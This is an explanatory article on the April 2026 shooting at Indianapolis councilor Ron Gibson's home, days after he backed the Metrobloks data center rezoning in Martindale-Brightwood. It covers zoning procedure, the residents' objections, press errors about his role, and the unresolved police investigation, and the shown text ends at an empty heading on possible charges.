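# The April 2026 shooting at Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson's home

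## Ron Gibson, his district and how Indianapolis approves data centers

Early on April 6, 2026, someone fired about 13 bullets into the front door of Indianapolis City-County Councilor Ron Gibson's home and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Five days earlier, the city's Metropolitan Development Commission, an appointed body that rules on land use, had approved a data center in Gibson's district, a project he supported. Police had arrested no one by May 4, according to Mirror Indy (2026), a nonprofit local newsroom.

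Gibson is a Democrat who represents District 8, on the northeast side of Indianapolis. The council has 25 elected members and legislates for both the city and surrounding Marion County. Gibson is in his third term on the council but his first for District 8, which is why some news reports date his service from 2023 and others call this his third term. He first served from 2000 to 2007, according to WFYI's *Meet the candidate for City-County Council District 8* (2023). A membership list in the council's journal for 2000 names him as one of four at-large members, who represented the whole county. By August 2005 he was in his second at-large term, according to Advance Indiana's *Ron Gibson Opposes HRO On Moral Grounds* (2005), a blog post about an unrelated ordinance. After about sixteen years off the council, he won the District 8 seat in November 2023 and took office on January 1, 2024.

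The only contest in that election was the Democratic primary, which Gibson won by 1,726 votes to 1,361, according to Ballotpedia's *Ron Gibson*. No Republican ran. His term ends on January 1, 2028. During the campaign Gibson, then 57 and a program manager at the health insurer Elevance Health, answered a questionnaire from WFYI, the local public radio station. He wrote that companies that receive tax breaks should pay at least $20 an hour, and he promised to "seek the community's input" on the district's environmental problems. Residents who later opposed the data center felt he had not listened to them.

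### Martindale-Brightwood

Metrobloks, the California developer behind the project, chose a vacant site in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood northeast of downtown. The neighborhood began as two railroad settlements. According to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis, Brightwood dates from 1872, its first residents were railroad workers, and Indianapolis annexed it in 1897. Martindale grew up to the west around a factory for railroad machinery. Black residents lived mostly in Martindale, while Brightwood drew white families of German, Irish and British descent.

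Most of the railroad businesses had left Brightwood by the 1940s. White residents began moving to the new suburbs, and lower-income Black families acquired most of the houses they left behind. Rauworth's *A timeline of environmental challenges and triumphs in Martindale-Brightwood* adds that redlining (the refusal of mortgages and other services in Black areas) and discriminatory housing policy limited where else in the city those families could live. In the 1970s, the construction of Interstate 70 destroyed homes and businesses in the area, and many more residents moved away.

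From 1946 to 1965, National Lead Industries ran a smelter on Hillside Avenue that recovered lead from scrap. The smelter contaminated the surrounding community's surface soil with lead, according to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management. Rauworth writes that the former smelter exploded in 1971, contaminating more soil, and that county health department blood tests between 2000 and 2009 found lead levels two to four times higher in the area's children than in other children.

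The lead cleanup took two decades. National Lead Industries removed soil from 224 properties between 2005 and 2007. Starting in 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency removed more than 25,000 tons of soil from another 103 properties, and it returned in 2024 to clear 48 more. Some yards are only partly clean. Crews there dug down one or two feet, laid orange plastic fencing flat over the lead that remained, and covered it with fresh soil. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Soil Management for Property Owners and Residents in the American Lead EAA* advises those owners never to dig below the fencing without special precautions. According to the same fact sheet, the project closed in December 2025 and there will be no further removal.

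Metrobloks had filed its petition two months before that. Elizabeth Gore, who chairs the neighborhood's Environmental Justice Collaborative, told reporters in November 2025 that residents had spent more than 16 years dealing with soil contamination and keeping new hazards away from homes. "We've worked too hard to keep this environment safe," she said in WFYI's *In long-polluted Martindale-Brightwood, residents challenge new data center proposal* (2025). This history explains much of the anger at the proposal, and at Gibson for backing it, better than anything particular to AI does.

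### Data centers and why they come to Indiana

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. It needs a great deal of electricity to run the computers, and cooling to remove the heat they produce. Data centers run websites and business software as well as AI, but demand from AI has sped up their construction. Developers call the largest ones "hyperscale," which usually means that they cover at least 10,000 square feet, hold 5,000 or more servers and draw more than 50 megawatts (Mirror Indy, 2026).

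Indiana offers developers large tracts of cheap land. The Midwest also has a relatively low risk of natural disasters, according to Axios' *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025). Indiana also attracts developers with tax relief, which the Indiana General Assembly expanded in *House Enrolled Act No. 1405* (2019). Under that law, a company pays no state sales tax on data center equipment if it invests enough within five years. The minimum ranges from $25 million to more than $150 million, depending on the county's population, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IN HB1405* (2019). Counties and cities may also exempt some of the equipment from property tax.

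The sums are large because the sales tax is 7 percent and a data center's equipment can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Government Technology, which covered the bill shortly before it became law, reported that it also exempted most of a center's electricity and that the exemptions would last 25 years, or longer for investments above $750 million. Strictly speaking, a tax abatement is a reduction in property tax that local officials grant to one developer for a fixed period, though local reporters often use the term for the state exemptions. A developer may seek an abatement in addition to those exemptions.

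Neighbors have raised similar objections at different Indianapolis sites. They expect noise, heavy use of water and power, higher electric bills and lower property values, and they doubt that a handful of permanent jobs justifies the tax breaks. In Martindale-Brightwood they also objected to the dozens of planned diesel backup generators. Construction unions have usually supported the projects. Jon Hooker, who heads the regional building trades council, told Mirror Indy that his group was "not carrying the water for data centers" and cared about the construction jobs. Someone could share all of the neighbors' objections without having an opinion about AI, so opponents of data centers can't be assumed to oppose the technology.

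### From petition to council

Indianapolis had no zoning category for data centers when these disputes began, so each case depended on how officials applied rules written for other buildings, mostly industrial ones. A developer whose plans do not fit the rules for a piece of land has two main options. It can ask for a rezoning, which changes what an owner may build there, or a variance, which grants an exception without changing the zoning map. Only a rezoning goes on to the elected council.

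A rezoning begins with a petition to the city's Department of Metropolitan Development. The department's staff notify nearby owners and registered neighborhood groups and recommend for or against the petition. It then goes to a hearing examiner, a lawyer under contract to the city, who hears both sides and makes her own recommendation. Anyone dissatisfied with her recommendation has five business days to appeal to the full Metropolitan Development Commission.

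The commission has nine unpaid, appointed members. On appeal, they hear the case afresh, giving the developer 15 minutes and the opponents 15 minutes between them, and then vote. A councilor may speak for either side, and for longer than anyone else, but has no vote. Gibson spoke for the data center at the hearing, and the commissioners approved it 6 to 2, as Mirror Indy (2026) reported at the time. Much of the later coverage of the shooting wrongly said he had voted for it on April 1.

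After the commission approves a rezoning, it certifies the proposal to the council, because a rezoning changes the law for that parcel and only the council can change the law. Under Indiana Code 36-7-4-608, as reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, the council may vote at its first regular meeting after certification to schedule a hearing, which requires a majority of those voting. If the council schedules no hearing, or schedules one and then fails to act by a set deadline, the rezoning takes effect as if the council had adopted it. To stop a project, the council therefore has to vote to hear the case and then vote to reject it, and the rejection needs 15 of the 25 votes.

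A call-down is a councilor's request for that hearing and a separate vote. Local reports differ on who may make one. On April 1, Mirror Indy wrote that "councilors could choose to review" the Metrobloks project individually, which suggests that any councilor could make the request. Two months earlier, the public radio station WFYI had added a clarification to *Martindale-Brightwood data center advances despite months of resident pushback* (2026) that only the councilor from the affected district may call down a rezoning.

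The wording of the statute falls between these accounts. The member in whose district the land lies "may submit a request to the president" of the council. *Engrossed Senate Bill No. 174* (Indiana General Assembly, 2014) added this provision. Read literally, it lets that councilor request a hearing, does not forbid other councilors from asking, and leaves the decision to the majority. In practice, the council has treated the request as the district councilor's alone. That councilor cannot defeat a rezoning alone, but can let it avoid a hearing by not requesting one. Jesse Brown tried to pull the Metrobloks rezoning from the agenda on May 4 and failed because he represents a different district, according to Mirror Indy and Indy Politics (2026).

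### Google in Franklin Township, Sabey in Decatur Township

The council had used the call-down seven months before the shooting. In 2025 Google sought to rezone 468 acres of farmland in Franklin Township, on the southeast side of the county, for a data center campus. Residents formed a group called Protect Franklin Township to oppose it, but lost before the hearing examiner and then before the commission. Their councilor, the Republican Michael-Paul Hart, took their side and asked the council for a hearing. On September 8 all 25 members voted for his motion (WRTV, *Council approves Sept. 22 public hearing on Google data center fate*, 2025).

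Councilors who supported a hearing did not necessarily oppose the project, but opposition grew over the next two weeks. By the night of the hearing, a majority of councilors opposed the rezoning, according to Mirror Indy (2025), and Axios reported that the request was expected to fail. Google's attorney announced the withdrawal before any vote, and hundreds of people in the council chamber cheered. Andrew Filler, who had organized the residents' group, pointed out in WFYI's *Google backs down from proposed data center after months of community pushback* (2025) that the company could file again in three months. Still, residents elsewhere in the city now had an example of a district councilor forcing Google to withdraw.

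Seattle-based Sabey Data Centers proposed a $4 billion center on 130 acres in Decatur Township, on the southwest side, with more than a million square feet of floor space and a power demand of 250 megawatts. The land was already zoned industrial, so Sabey asked only for variances. The commission approved them on March 18, 2026, two weeks before the Metrobloks vote, and the council had no rezoning to call down. Pat Andrews, who leads the land use committee of the township's civic council, called this "deliberate to deprive us of our rights" in Indiana Public Media's *Indianapolis approves plan to build $4B data center in Decatur Township* (2026). Sabey argued that the existing industrial designation suited the project.

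The district's councilor, Josh Bain, had negotiated with Sabey since the summer of 2025, and said that without a call-down he had focused on winning protections for the neighborhood. Reports differ on whether he backed the project. Indiana Public Media reported that he pledged his support, while Mirror Indy changed its headline to reflect that he had not supported it. Residents felt let down, and Bain apologized to them at the hearing. Residents had wanted the commission to wait until the city had written rules for data centers. That demand grew into a campaign for a moratorium later in 2026.

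Metrobloks, like Google, needed a rezoning, so the council could have taken up the Martindale-Brightwood project and rejected it. But only Gibson could request a hearing, and he told Mirror Indy after the April 1 vote that he did not intend to.

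## The Metrobloks data center proposal and Gibson's part in it

Lawyers for Metrobloks, a Los Angeles startup, contacted Gibson in the summer of 2025, before the company had filed any application with the city. At a meeting between the company and residents on September 23, Gibson told reporters that he had given the project his initial support but that this support was "contingent upon neighborhood leaders buying in," according to Mirror Indy (2025).

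The leaders who spoke in public opposed it. On October 11 Gibson emailed residents a document listing the company's commitments, and one resident replied that he was not listening to his constituents. Two days later nearly 100 people protested at 25th Street and Sherman Drive, stopping traffic. Residents expected a second public meeting later that month, but Paula Brooks of the Hoosier Environmental Council, an advocacy group, said Metrobloks backed out and asked to meet community leaders privately instead. Brooks was advising Protect Martindale Brightwood, a coalition local leaders had formed to fight the project, and she said the coalition would accept "no deals done in the dark."

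Metrobloks filed its rezoning petition on October 16. Gibson no longer mentioned the neighborhood's leaders in his comments for WFYI's *Metrobloks files re-zoning proposal with Indianapolis for Martindale Brightwood data center*. He said residents would pay none of the project's utility costs and that "we will hold them accountable for that."

### The site and the request

Metrobloks planned to invest about $500 million in two buildings on 13.68 acres at 2505 North Sherman Drive, the site of the Sherman Drive-In Theater until it closed in the 1980s. Almost everyone on both sides called the land vacant, although city planners recorded its current use as truck and trailer parking. It is also a brownfield, land that earlier industrial use may have contaminated.

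The Department of Metropolitan Development (2026) described the request in a staff report for the first hearing. The site was already zoned for light industry. Metrobloks asked for a more flexible commercial district that would allow a data center, offices and everything the industrial zoning allowed. It also asked for three exceptions. The buildings would be 70 feet tall, above the district's limit of 38 feet, and would have 60 parking spaces instead of the roughly 112 required by the usual ratio of one per 1,500 square feet. The company also wanted an exemption from the rule that the front of a building stand no more than 65 feet from the street.

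Several news reports wrongly said that the last exception would let the data center stand closer to the road than the rules allowed. Mirror Indy reporter Darian Benson correctly described it in a notice of the hearing as an exception to the maximum distance from the road. The exception would let the company build farther back, and it proposed a small public park between the building and the street.

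City planners recommended approval, mainly because the city's comprehensive plan reserves the site for light industry. Their conditions required Metrobloks to put sound barriers around its generators and cooling equipment, test equipment only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., and explain how it would measure noise at the property line. The plan also advises against light industry next to residential areas, and single-family houses stand across North Sherman Drive from the site. The planners did not explain how they had weighed that advice.

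Supporters estimated that the data center would bring the city $10 million a year in property tax. Metrobloks also pledged $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood. Its chief executive, Ernest Popescu, said on April 1 that the infrastructure money could grow to $20 million, depending on the size of the tax abatement the company was still negotiating with the city. He seemed to mean that a larger payment would require a larger abatement, in which case the city would in effect have funded part of the payment by giving up tax.

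In his statement after the vote, Gibson counted the $2.5 million as already committed and said that at least $20 million in additional investment could follow (Rauworth, 2026, *Metrobloks data center moves forward in Martindale Brightwood after rezoning approval*). Popescu had offered $20 million as a possible total that depended on a tax break, not as a minimum on top of the original pledge.

### Power, water and noise

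Metrobloks presented its data center as small and self-sufficient. WFYI reported that, in a letter filed with the petition, the company said it would buy electricity through contracts with AES Indiana, the local utility, and would not draw on the residential grid. But AES Indiana supplies all of its roughly 531,000 customers from the same power plants. A contract could determine who pays for new equipment, but the data center would still draw power from the plants that supply everyone else.

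Metrobloks also had no contract yet with the utility, AES Indiana. Mirror Indy (2026) found that while the project was awaiting approval, the utility had sent only a "will serve" letter saying it could meet the company's needs. AES Indiana said that large customers pay the full cost of the generation and infrastructure they need. Ben Inskeep, program director at the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, said such an arrangement would be unique in Indiana and that its terms would decide whether households paid more. "We don't have anything in writing yet," he said. Gibson's assurance that residents would pay nothing therefore relied on a promise by the company.

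The project would draw 53 megawatts, about 1.4 percent of AES Indiana's generating capacity and enough for 26,500 to 53,000 homes by the ratio Mirror Indy used. *$500m Data Center Approved For Construction Outside Indianapolis* (Young, 2026), a trade listing, put the eventual capacity at 72 megawatts. Metrobloks said it does not build hyperscale data centers, but both the 53- and 72-megawatt figures exceed the usual 50-megawatt mark for one. The project was still far smaller than Sabey's, at 250 megawatts.

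The company's claims about water are more credible. It proposed closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water instead of evaporating it to carry off heat. Filling the system would take about 19,000 gallons for the first building and 47,500 for the second, or 66,500 in all. After that, the facility would use between zero and 3,325 gallons a year, according to filings described by Mirror Indy (2025), citing the Indianapolis Business Journal. The upper figure is 5 percent of the initial fill, which matches Popescu's forecast that 5 percent would evaporate, though these are all the company's own projections.

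A far larger number appeared in coverage of the shooting. In *13 Shots Fired at Indianapolis Councilman's Home*, an article on the technology site Gadget Review, Barrientos listed as a key point that the project "consumes 5 million gallons daily," but later gave that amount only as what data centers in general might use. The number comes from estimates for the largest facilities. Axios (2025), citing the environmental group Alliance for the Great Lakes, reported that hyperscale centers with evaporative cooling use 1 million to 5 million gallons a day. The Indiana Geological and Water Survey also gives 5 million gallons as the upper limit for larger data centers, and lists closed-loop cooling as one way to use less.

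The figure of five million gallons a day did not refer to the Sherman Drive site. That much water would fill both of Metrobloks' cooling systems about 75 times a day. The company's numbers leave out the water that power plants use to generate the center's electricity, and nobody in the dispute appears to have calculated that amount.

The company's own noise study supported some of the residents' fears. Indianapolis sets no decibel limits, so the consultants used limits of 55 decibels at the edge of a residential lot and 65 at the edge of a commercial one, based on standards from other Indiana municipalities and federal guidelines. They found that the water chillers and generators would exceed those levels and recommended sound barriers around both. The plans include 36 generators, 25 for the larger building and 11 for the smaller one. One opponent interviewed for WRTV's *Martindale-Brightwood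 residents encourage neighbors to speak out against proposed data center* expected up to 30.

### The residents' case

Much of the organized opposition came through One Voice Martindale Brightwood, an umbrella organization of neighborhood groups. Cierra Johnson, its vice president and later its president, also spoke for Protect Martindale Brightwood. She argued mainly that this data center did not fit what residents had already decided they wanted, and less that data centers are bad in themselves. In August 2025 the neighborhood had celebrated a five-year quality-of-life plan that local organizations and residents had worked on for three years, according to WFYI's *Martindale Brightwood celebrates new five-year quality of life plan* (2025). The plan's goals included environmental justice, and Johnson said that the city had certified it and that residents had their own ideas for the lot.

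Pollution came up at nearly every meeting. Residents who had lived through the lead cleanup did not want a builder disturbing the soil of another old industrial site, or diesel generators running near their houses. Johnson blamed pollution for the land's long vacancy, according to WRTV's *Hearing examiner recommends approval for Metrobloks data center despite community pushback* (2026). Tyler Ochs, the company's attorney, answered that an assessment in September 2025 had found no recognized environmental conditions and called for no further action. That was a phase one assessment, which normally relies on records and a site visit and does not include soil samples. Neither side had shown what was in the soil, but Ochs said the company would test it continuously during construction.

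The location troubled people as much as the equipment did. The site is near a public library branch, local businesses and one of the area's few grocery stores, and directly across from several homes. Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, pointed out that the city had no zoning category for data centers. He told the commissioners that if they would allow one beside a library and a grocery store, "a data center can go anywhere." Other opponents carried signs that read "Data centers are the new redlining."

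Residents also doubted that they would gain much. In its filings, Metrobloks promised dozens of jobs during construction and fewer, highly skilled ones afterward, and said it was open to training local people. City planners supported the parking exception because a data center employs so few people. Johnson called the $2.5 million "pennies in exchange for our health and well being." Delma Williams, who grew up in the neighborhood, said in WFYI's *Martindale Brightwood residents call on Mayor Hogsett to stop data center development* (2026) that the lot had been empty for 40 years and could stay empty for 40 more if nobody had anything better to offer the community.

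Very little of this concerned AI. Ochs said the company would lease space to tenants such as hospitals, banks and schools, who might use it for email, cloud storage or AI. State Representative Gregory Porter, an Indianapolis Democrat who spoke for the residents on April 1, criticized "big tech oligarchs" for reshaping local communities, but his specific complaints were about electric bills, the environment, jobs and officials who had ignored their constituents.

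### The hearings of February and March

Neighborhood organizations twice got the first hearing postponed, from December 11 to January 15 and then to February 12. They used the time to organize, and on January 8 residents met at Oasis of Hope Baptist Church to study the plans and question local experts. Brittany York, who had helped organize the campaign against Google in Franklin Township, urged them to keep showing up and "be loud." Gibson did not attend, according to WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood residents warn proposed data center could repeat history* (2026).

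Two days before the hearing, residents asked Mayor Joe Hogsett to intervene. A spokesperson replied that the administration, like its predecessors, stayed out of zoning decisions. Brooks objected that Hogsett also chaired Indy Economic Development, a city-affiliated nonprofit that helps shape large projects, but the mayor did not change his position.

Half an hour before the February 12 hearing, six Democratic councilors asked Metrobloks to pause or withdraw its petition until the city had clear expectations for data centers. They were Vop Osili, Rena Allen, Dan Boots, Keith Graves, Carlos Perkins and Leroy Robinson. In a joint statement, they said they stood with the neighborhood, which had endured "decades of industrial neglect," Mirror Indy (2026) reported. Jesse Brown, a councilor from another district, spoke against the project at the hearing. He said it was easy to compare a beautiful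 picture of a new building with a derelict lot and assume the building was the better use.

Gibson argued for the project. In a letter to the commission he had called it "a rare and significant opportunity" to make a dormant site productive, and argued that its small scale set it apart from other data centers. At the hearing he said that the land had contributed nothing to the neighborhood for more than 40 years. He acknowledged that residents had raised valid concerns, and said he would not support the request if he believed it imposed "new or unreasonable burdens on nearby homes or businesses." In September he had made his support depend on the agreement of neighborhood leaders, but he was now judging for himself whether the project would harm the neighborhood.

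The hearing examiner, Judy Weerts Hall, recommended approval, citing the closed-loop cooling and the company's plans for an electrical substation. Denell Howard, a local pastor, said he had yet to meet a resident who supported the data center. Opponents appealed to the full commission.

The commissioners were due to hear the proposal on March 4, but early in that meeting Gibson asked for a delay, and they agreed unanimously to wait until April 1. He said he would spend the next 30 days trying to "inform the community more about the benefits of this project," according to WRTV's *Department of Metropolitan Development Commission approves delay in zoning decision*. Erica Davis of Protect Martindale Brightwood thought he had acted "not on our behalf, but on the behalf of Metrobloks," and took the delay as a sign that the company felt pressure. Gibson's explanation supports at least part of her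 reading, since he wanted the time to persuade residents and did not suggest that their objections might change his mind.

### April 1

Before the April 1 hearing, dozens of opponents gathered outside the City-County Building and chanted, "Who keeps us safe? We keep us safe." The hearing lasted about two hours. Ochs told the commissioners that the project would broaden the tax base and that Metrobloks would pay all its infrastructure and utility costs, according to Indiana Public Media's *Controversial data center is approved for Indianapolis neighborhood* (2026).

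The audience booed Gibson when he stepped up to speak. He told the commission that construction would support roughly 300 jobs over three years, far more than the "dozens" in Metrobloks' filings. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reported that shortly afterward someone asked everyone who disapproved of the project to stand, and most of the room did.

The commissioners then voted 6 to 2 for the rezoning. They had asked questions during the hearing but did not explain their votes. A Mirror Indy photo shows Gibson smiling as people in the audience shouted at him. Porter called the decision "a slap in the face to the Martindale-Brightwood community." Johnson hoped Metrobloks would still "pack up their things and go home," but she also said residents were open to reworking the project with the company.

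In a statement after the vote, Gibson said the project had met the city's land use standards and would bring investment, jobs and long-term tax revenue for infrastructure, housing and essential services. He said he would work to ensure the company's commitments are "meaningful, enforceable, and directly benefit residents," which suggests he did not consider them settled. He also said he would not call the rezoning down when it reached the council. After the shooting, he repeated that he had made the right decision and said the project would help the district move "from blight to opportunity."

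### Gibson did not vote on April 1

Gibson never had a vote on the project, though much of the national coverage of the shooting reported that he did. Dorgan (2026) wrote in Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* that the shooting came days after Gibson "voted in favor" of the project and that he had "defended his vote" in a statement on April 1. The statement that Dorgan quoted contains no such defense. In it, Gibson said, "I support the Commission's decision to approve the rezoning," which is how someone would describe a decision made by others. A photo caption in the same article correctly described him as speaking before the commission.

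Other reports made the mistake more directly. *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) stated that Gibson "was among the city's leaders who voted 6-2." The Washington Examiner's headline began *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* and ended "after voting in favor of new data center," although the article attributed the approval only to "city leaders." ABC News's *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home after vote* (Sarnoff, 2026) avoided the error in its text, but a reader could easily take the headline to mean that Gibson had voted.

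Accurate reporting was available at the time, since Angelo (2026), in *A councilmember backed a data center project*, wrote in Fortune on April 7 that Gibson was not on the commission. Outsiders can easily confuse the commission with the council, because both rule on rezonings and the council appoints some of the commissioners. The Metropolitan Development Commission's 2026 roster lists Brandon Herget and Brent Lyle among the council's appointees and its president, John J. Dillon III, among the mayor's. A reporter who knew that a city body had voted and that a councilor supported the result could have assumed, without checking, that he was one of the voters.

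The error matters because it misrepresents how Gibson used his considerable influence. He spoke for the project at both hearings, wrote to the commission in its favor, and obtained the March delay. His most important decision, announced after the vote, was not to call the rezoning down. This let the council approve it in a batch with the commission's other recommendations, "nearly guaranteeing its passage," according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

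A call-down might not have stopped the data center. The council would probably have granted Gibson a hearing, as it had in the Google case, but opponents needed 15 votes to reject the project. By April 1, only seven councilors had publicly opposed it or asked for a pause: Brown and the six who signed the February statement. Residents would have had to win over at least eight more, and Gibson's decision meant they could not try to do so at a public hearing.

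## The shooting on April 6 and the police investigation

Shortly before 1 a.m. on Monday, April 6, the day after Easter, someone fired repeatedly at the front door of Gibson's home. Gibson and his 8-year-old son were inside, but neither was hurt. Officers arrived just after 9 a.m. They found multiple bullet holes in the door and a shattered glass storm door, according to *Councilor Ron Gibson’s Indy Home Targeted in Shooting*, an early report from local radio station WIBC. Whoever came to the house also left a handwritten note by the door, in a zip-closed bag, that read "NO DATA CENTERS."

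Police confirmed the damage, but most of the other details come from Gibson. He gave the time of the shooting, the number of shots and the wording of the note in a written statement that afternoon and in interviews that evening. The council's communications office sent news agencies a photograph of the door. Fox News (2026) published an Indianapolis Star photographer's pictures of investigators examining the bullet holes.

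### Gibson's accounts of the night

Gibson wrote in his statement, which WRTV published in full, that the shooting happened between about 12:45 and 12:50 a.m. He wrote that he "immediately ran to" his son and reassured him. The bullets struck a few steps from the dining room table, where the boy had played with his Legos the day before.

That evening Gibson attended the council's monthly meeting and spoke to reporters there. Indy Politics, Axios and WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* each published what he told them. He also spoke to the television station FOX59. Nightingale's article in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, *Indianapolis city councilor’s home shot up days after backing controversial data center*, carried FOX59's account to a national audience. The versions differ in several details.

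| Gibson's account | Shots | What woke him | His son |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement, in WRTV | 13 | Gunfire | Woke too, and Gibson reassured him |
| Interview, in Indy Politics | 13 to 15 | A sound he took for breaking glass | Asleep when the shooting began, and still unaware of it |
| Interview, in Axios | 13 | Breaking glass | Woke to the same sound |
| Interview, in WIBC | At least 15 | Breaking glass | Woke to the same sound, and Gibson "shielded" him |
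| FOX59 interview, in Nightingale | No number attributed to him | Gunfire | Not mentioned |

The police arrived eight hours after the shooting. In interviews, Gibson said he heard something break but did not connect it with a gun, and he found the bullet holes after he got up. "When I woke up in the morning and saw the gunshots, I was shocked," he told Indy Politics. FOX59 also reported that the call was late because he had not noticed the holes until morning.

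Gibson's written statement said he heard gunfire at his door, but he issued it after he had seen the door and knew what had made the noise. He may not have recognized the sound as gunfire when he heard it, which could explain why he did not call the police at once. The sound of breaking glass probably came from the storm door, whose pane shattered in the shooting. Someone waking suddenly could have registered the glass and not the shots. He could also have missed the damage in the dark, because a storm door hangs outside the main door.

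Gibson's remarks about his son are harder to reconcile. According to the statement, the boy woke up and his father comforted him, but that evening Gibson said, "My son is unaware of any of the events." Both could be true if the boy woke to a crash, heard from his father that he was safe and never learned that someone had shot at the house. Gibson said he had shielded his son from the event and, according to WIBC, from certain rooms of the house. He may have meant he kept the boy from seeing the damage.

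The number of shots also comes from Gibson. In the statements quoted by news organizations, police referred to evidence of gunshots but gave no count. Angelo wrote that Gibson had found 13 bullet holes, but Gibson's statement was about 13 rounds fired, which could differ from the number of holes. ABC7 Chicago's *Shooter fires at home of Indianapolis city-county councilor* (2026) reported "more than one dozen shots," and the Indianapolis Recorder, a Black-owned weekly, reported more than a dozen rounds. Both phrases fit Gibson's 13 and neither looks like a separate count, so they don't support a figure of exactly 12. The best available number is about 13, and the upper end of what Gibson told reporters is 15.

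### What the note shows

WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026) included Gibson's photograph of the note, the three words handwritten on a piece of paper. CBS News described the zip-closed bag. Gibson's statement placed the note on his doorstep, and The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member’s home* placed it under his doormat.

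Police did not mention the note in the statements quoted in local coverage, so the public knows about it from Gibson's description and photographs. Police have not said whether they recovered evidence such as fingerprints or DNA from the paper or the bag.

Whoever left the note almost certainly wanted Gibson to connect the gunfire with data centers. The timing supports this, because five days earlier he had spoken for the Metrobloks project before a hostile audience and then announced that he would not call it down. Someone wrote the note and sealed it in a bag, probably before reaching the house, so the shooting was unlikely to have been a sudden impulse.

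Several national outlets described a political motive for the shooting. CBS News called it "what appeared to be a politically motivated shooting," and Angelo used similar words. They had the note and the timing as evidence, but no suspect, confession or police statement about motive. The Associated Press (AP, 2026) was more careful and wrote that the details behind the shooting were "not yet clear." A political motive is still the most natural explanation of the note. Someone with a private grudge, or someone who wanted to discredit the project's opponents, could have used the data center dispute as cover, but no published evidence supports either possibility.

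The note does not identify its writer. Gibson wrote that "an individual" had fired the shots, and many reporters repeated the singular, but in his published accounts he described what he heard and did not mention seeing anyone. One person could have done everything, or one could have driven while another fired, and the note's writer might not have been the shooter.

The writer of the note did not name Gibson, Metrobloks or Martindale-Brightwood. By April 2026 people in several parts of the city had fought data centers, and the commission had approved the Sabey project in Decatur Township less than three weeks before the shooting. The writer could have been a neighbor, an opponent of another project or somebody from outside Indianapolis. The writer also did not mention AI, so treating the shooting as an attack on AI requires an assumption about why the writer objected to data centers.

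Protect Martindale Brightwood, the coalition fighting the project, denied any connection to the shooting the day it happened. "Violence has no place in our community or our advocacy," it said in a social media post quoted by CBS News, adding that any signage or messaging at the scene was "not affiliated with our organization." The denial does not rule out a sympathizer acting alone, because the coalition can't vouch for everyone who came to its meetings or shared its views. Neither Gibson nor the police publicly accused the coalition or any of its members, and no published evidence connects them to the shooting.

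### Reactions in Indianapolis

Council President Maggie Lewis called the gunfire and the note "an alarming and unacceptable escalation" in a statement on Monday. She said no elected official or resident should fear for their safety because of "their public service or policy positions," and asked anyone with information to cooperate with the police. At the council meeting that night, she told Gibson, "It's unacceptable, and I apologize that this happened to you," according to WFYI.

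The Metrobloks rezoning was not on that night's agenda. The council had requested additional security for the meeting, a spokesperson told WRTV, and Indy Politics described a visible police presence. Sara Hindi, the council's chief communications officer, told Axios that committee meetings later in the week would probably also have extra security. Individual councilors had not asked for more protection.

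Gibson told reporters at the meeting that he would keep coming to work every day. He had written earlier, "This will not deter me," and promised to serve his district "with integrity and respect for all voices." He told WIBC it was "obvious that it was a targeted attack." In the Indy Politics interview, he said that his faith called him to forgive the person responsible and that he "would just ask why."

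Mayor Joe Hogsett said that violence was never the answer and that no family should face it at home. He also said the city was "dedicating all available resources" to finding those responsible, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The council's Republican caucus reacted as strongly as Gibson's fellow Democrats, saying it was "outraged and disturbed" and hoped police would quickly bring the perpetrator to justice. Minority leader Brian Mowery said, "This isn't the Wild West," and told frustrated residents to use the ballot box instead. He added, according to Indy Politics, that disliking what a politician had done gave nobody the right to shoot at a house. Mowery was assuming that the shooter objected to Gibson's support for the data center. He may well have been right, but he spoke on the first day of the investigation, before police had named anyone.

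Metrobloks said it was "shocked and deeply saddened" and relieved that nobody was physically hurt. The company told ABC News that debate over public projects must stay within "respect, safety, and the rule of law."

Protect Martindale Brightwood condemned the shooting and sought to keep it from discrediting months of lawful opposition. It restated its objections about the environment, neighborhood stability and residents' say in the decision, and said it would pursue them through dialogue and "lawful action." "We will not allow violence to define this movement," the coalition said in a statement reported by Mirror Indy (2026). Neither the coalition nor Gibson changed position on the project after the shooting.

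### The investigation

An FBI spokesperson told ABC News that the Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department (IMPD) is leading the investigation. The department's North District Violent Crimes Task Force is handling the case with the FBI's help. An evidence technician photographed the scene and collected evidence on April 6.

The Department of Homeland Security's role is less clear. Gibson thanked the department in his statement, and Indy Politics reported that it had people at the scene, as did the FBI. Fox News cited FOX59 as saying the department was assisting. But police mentioned only the FBI as a partner in their statements.

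On the first day police described the shooting as an "isolated, targeted incident," and almost every report repeated the phrase. "Targeted" means that detectives thought the shooter had chosen this house, rather than fired at random or hit it by mistake. Police normally call an incident "isolated" when they see no sign that it is part of a series or that the wider public is in danger. Neither word indicates how many people took part or whether they belonged to a group. The Indiana Lawyer reported the description as something detectives believed. They had reached that view within hours of arriving at the house and could have revised it later.

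Police asked anyone with information to contact the department or Crime Stoppers of Central Indiana, the Indianapolis Recorder reported. They had not identified a suspect by the end of Monday. On Tuesday, April 7, The Washington Times reported that police had made no arrests. The department did not immediately answer Angelo's request for an update.

The latest confirmed update is from May 4, four weeks after the shooting, when WFYI reported in its coverage of the council's data center vote that no one had been arrested. No report of an arrest appears to have followed by early December 2026. This is weaker evidence than a police statement, because detectives can identify a suspect or stop making progress without announcing it.

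### Possible charges

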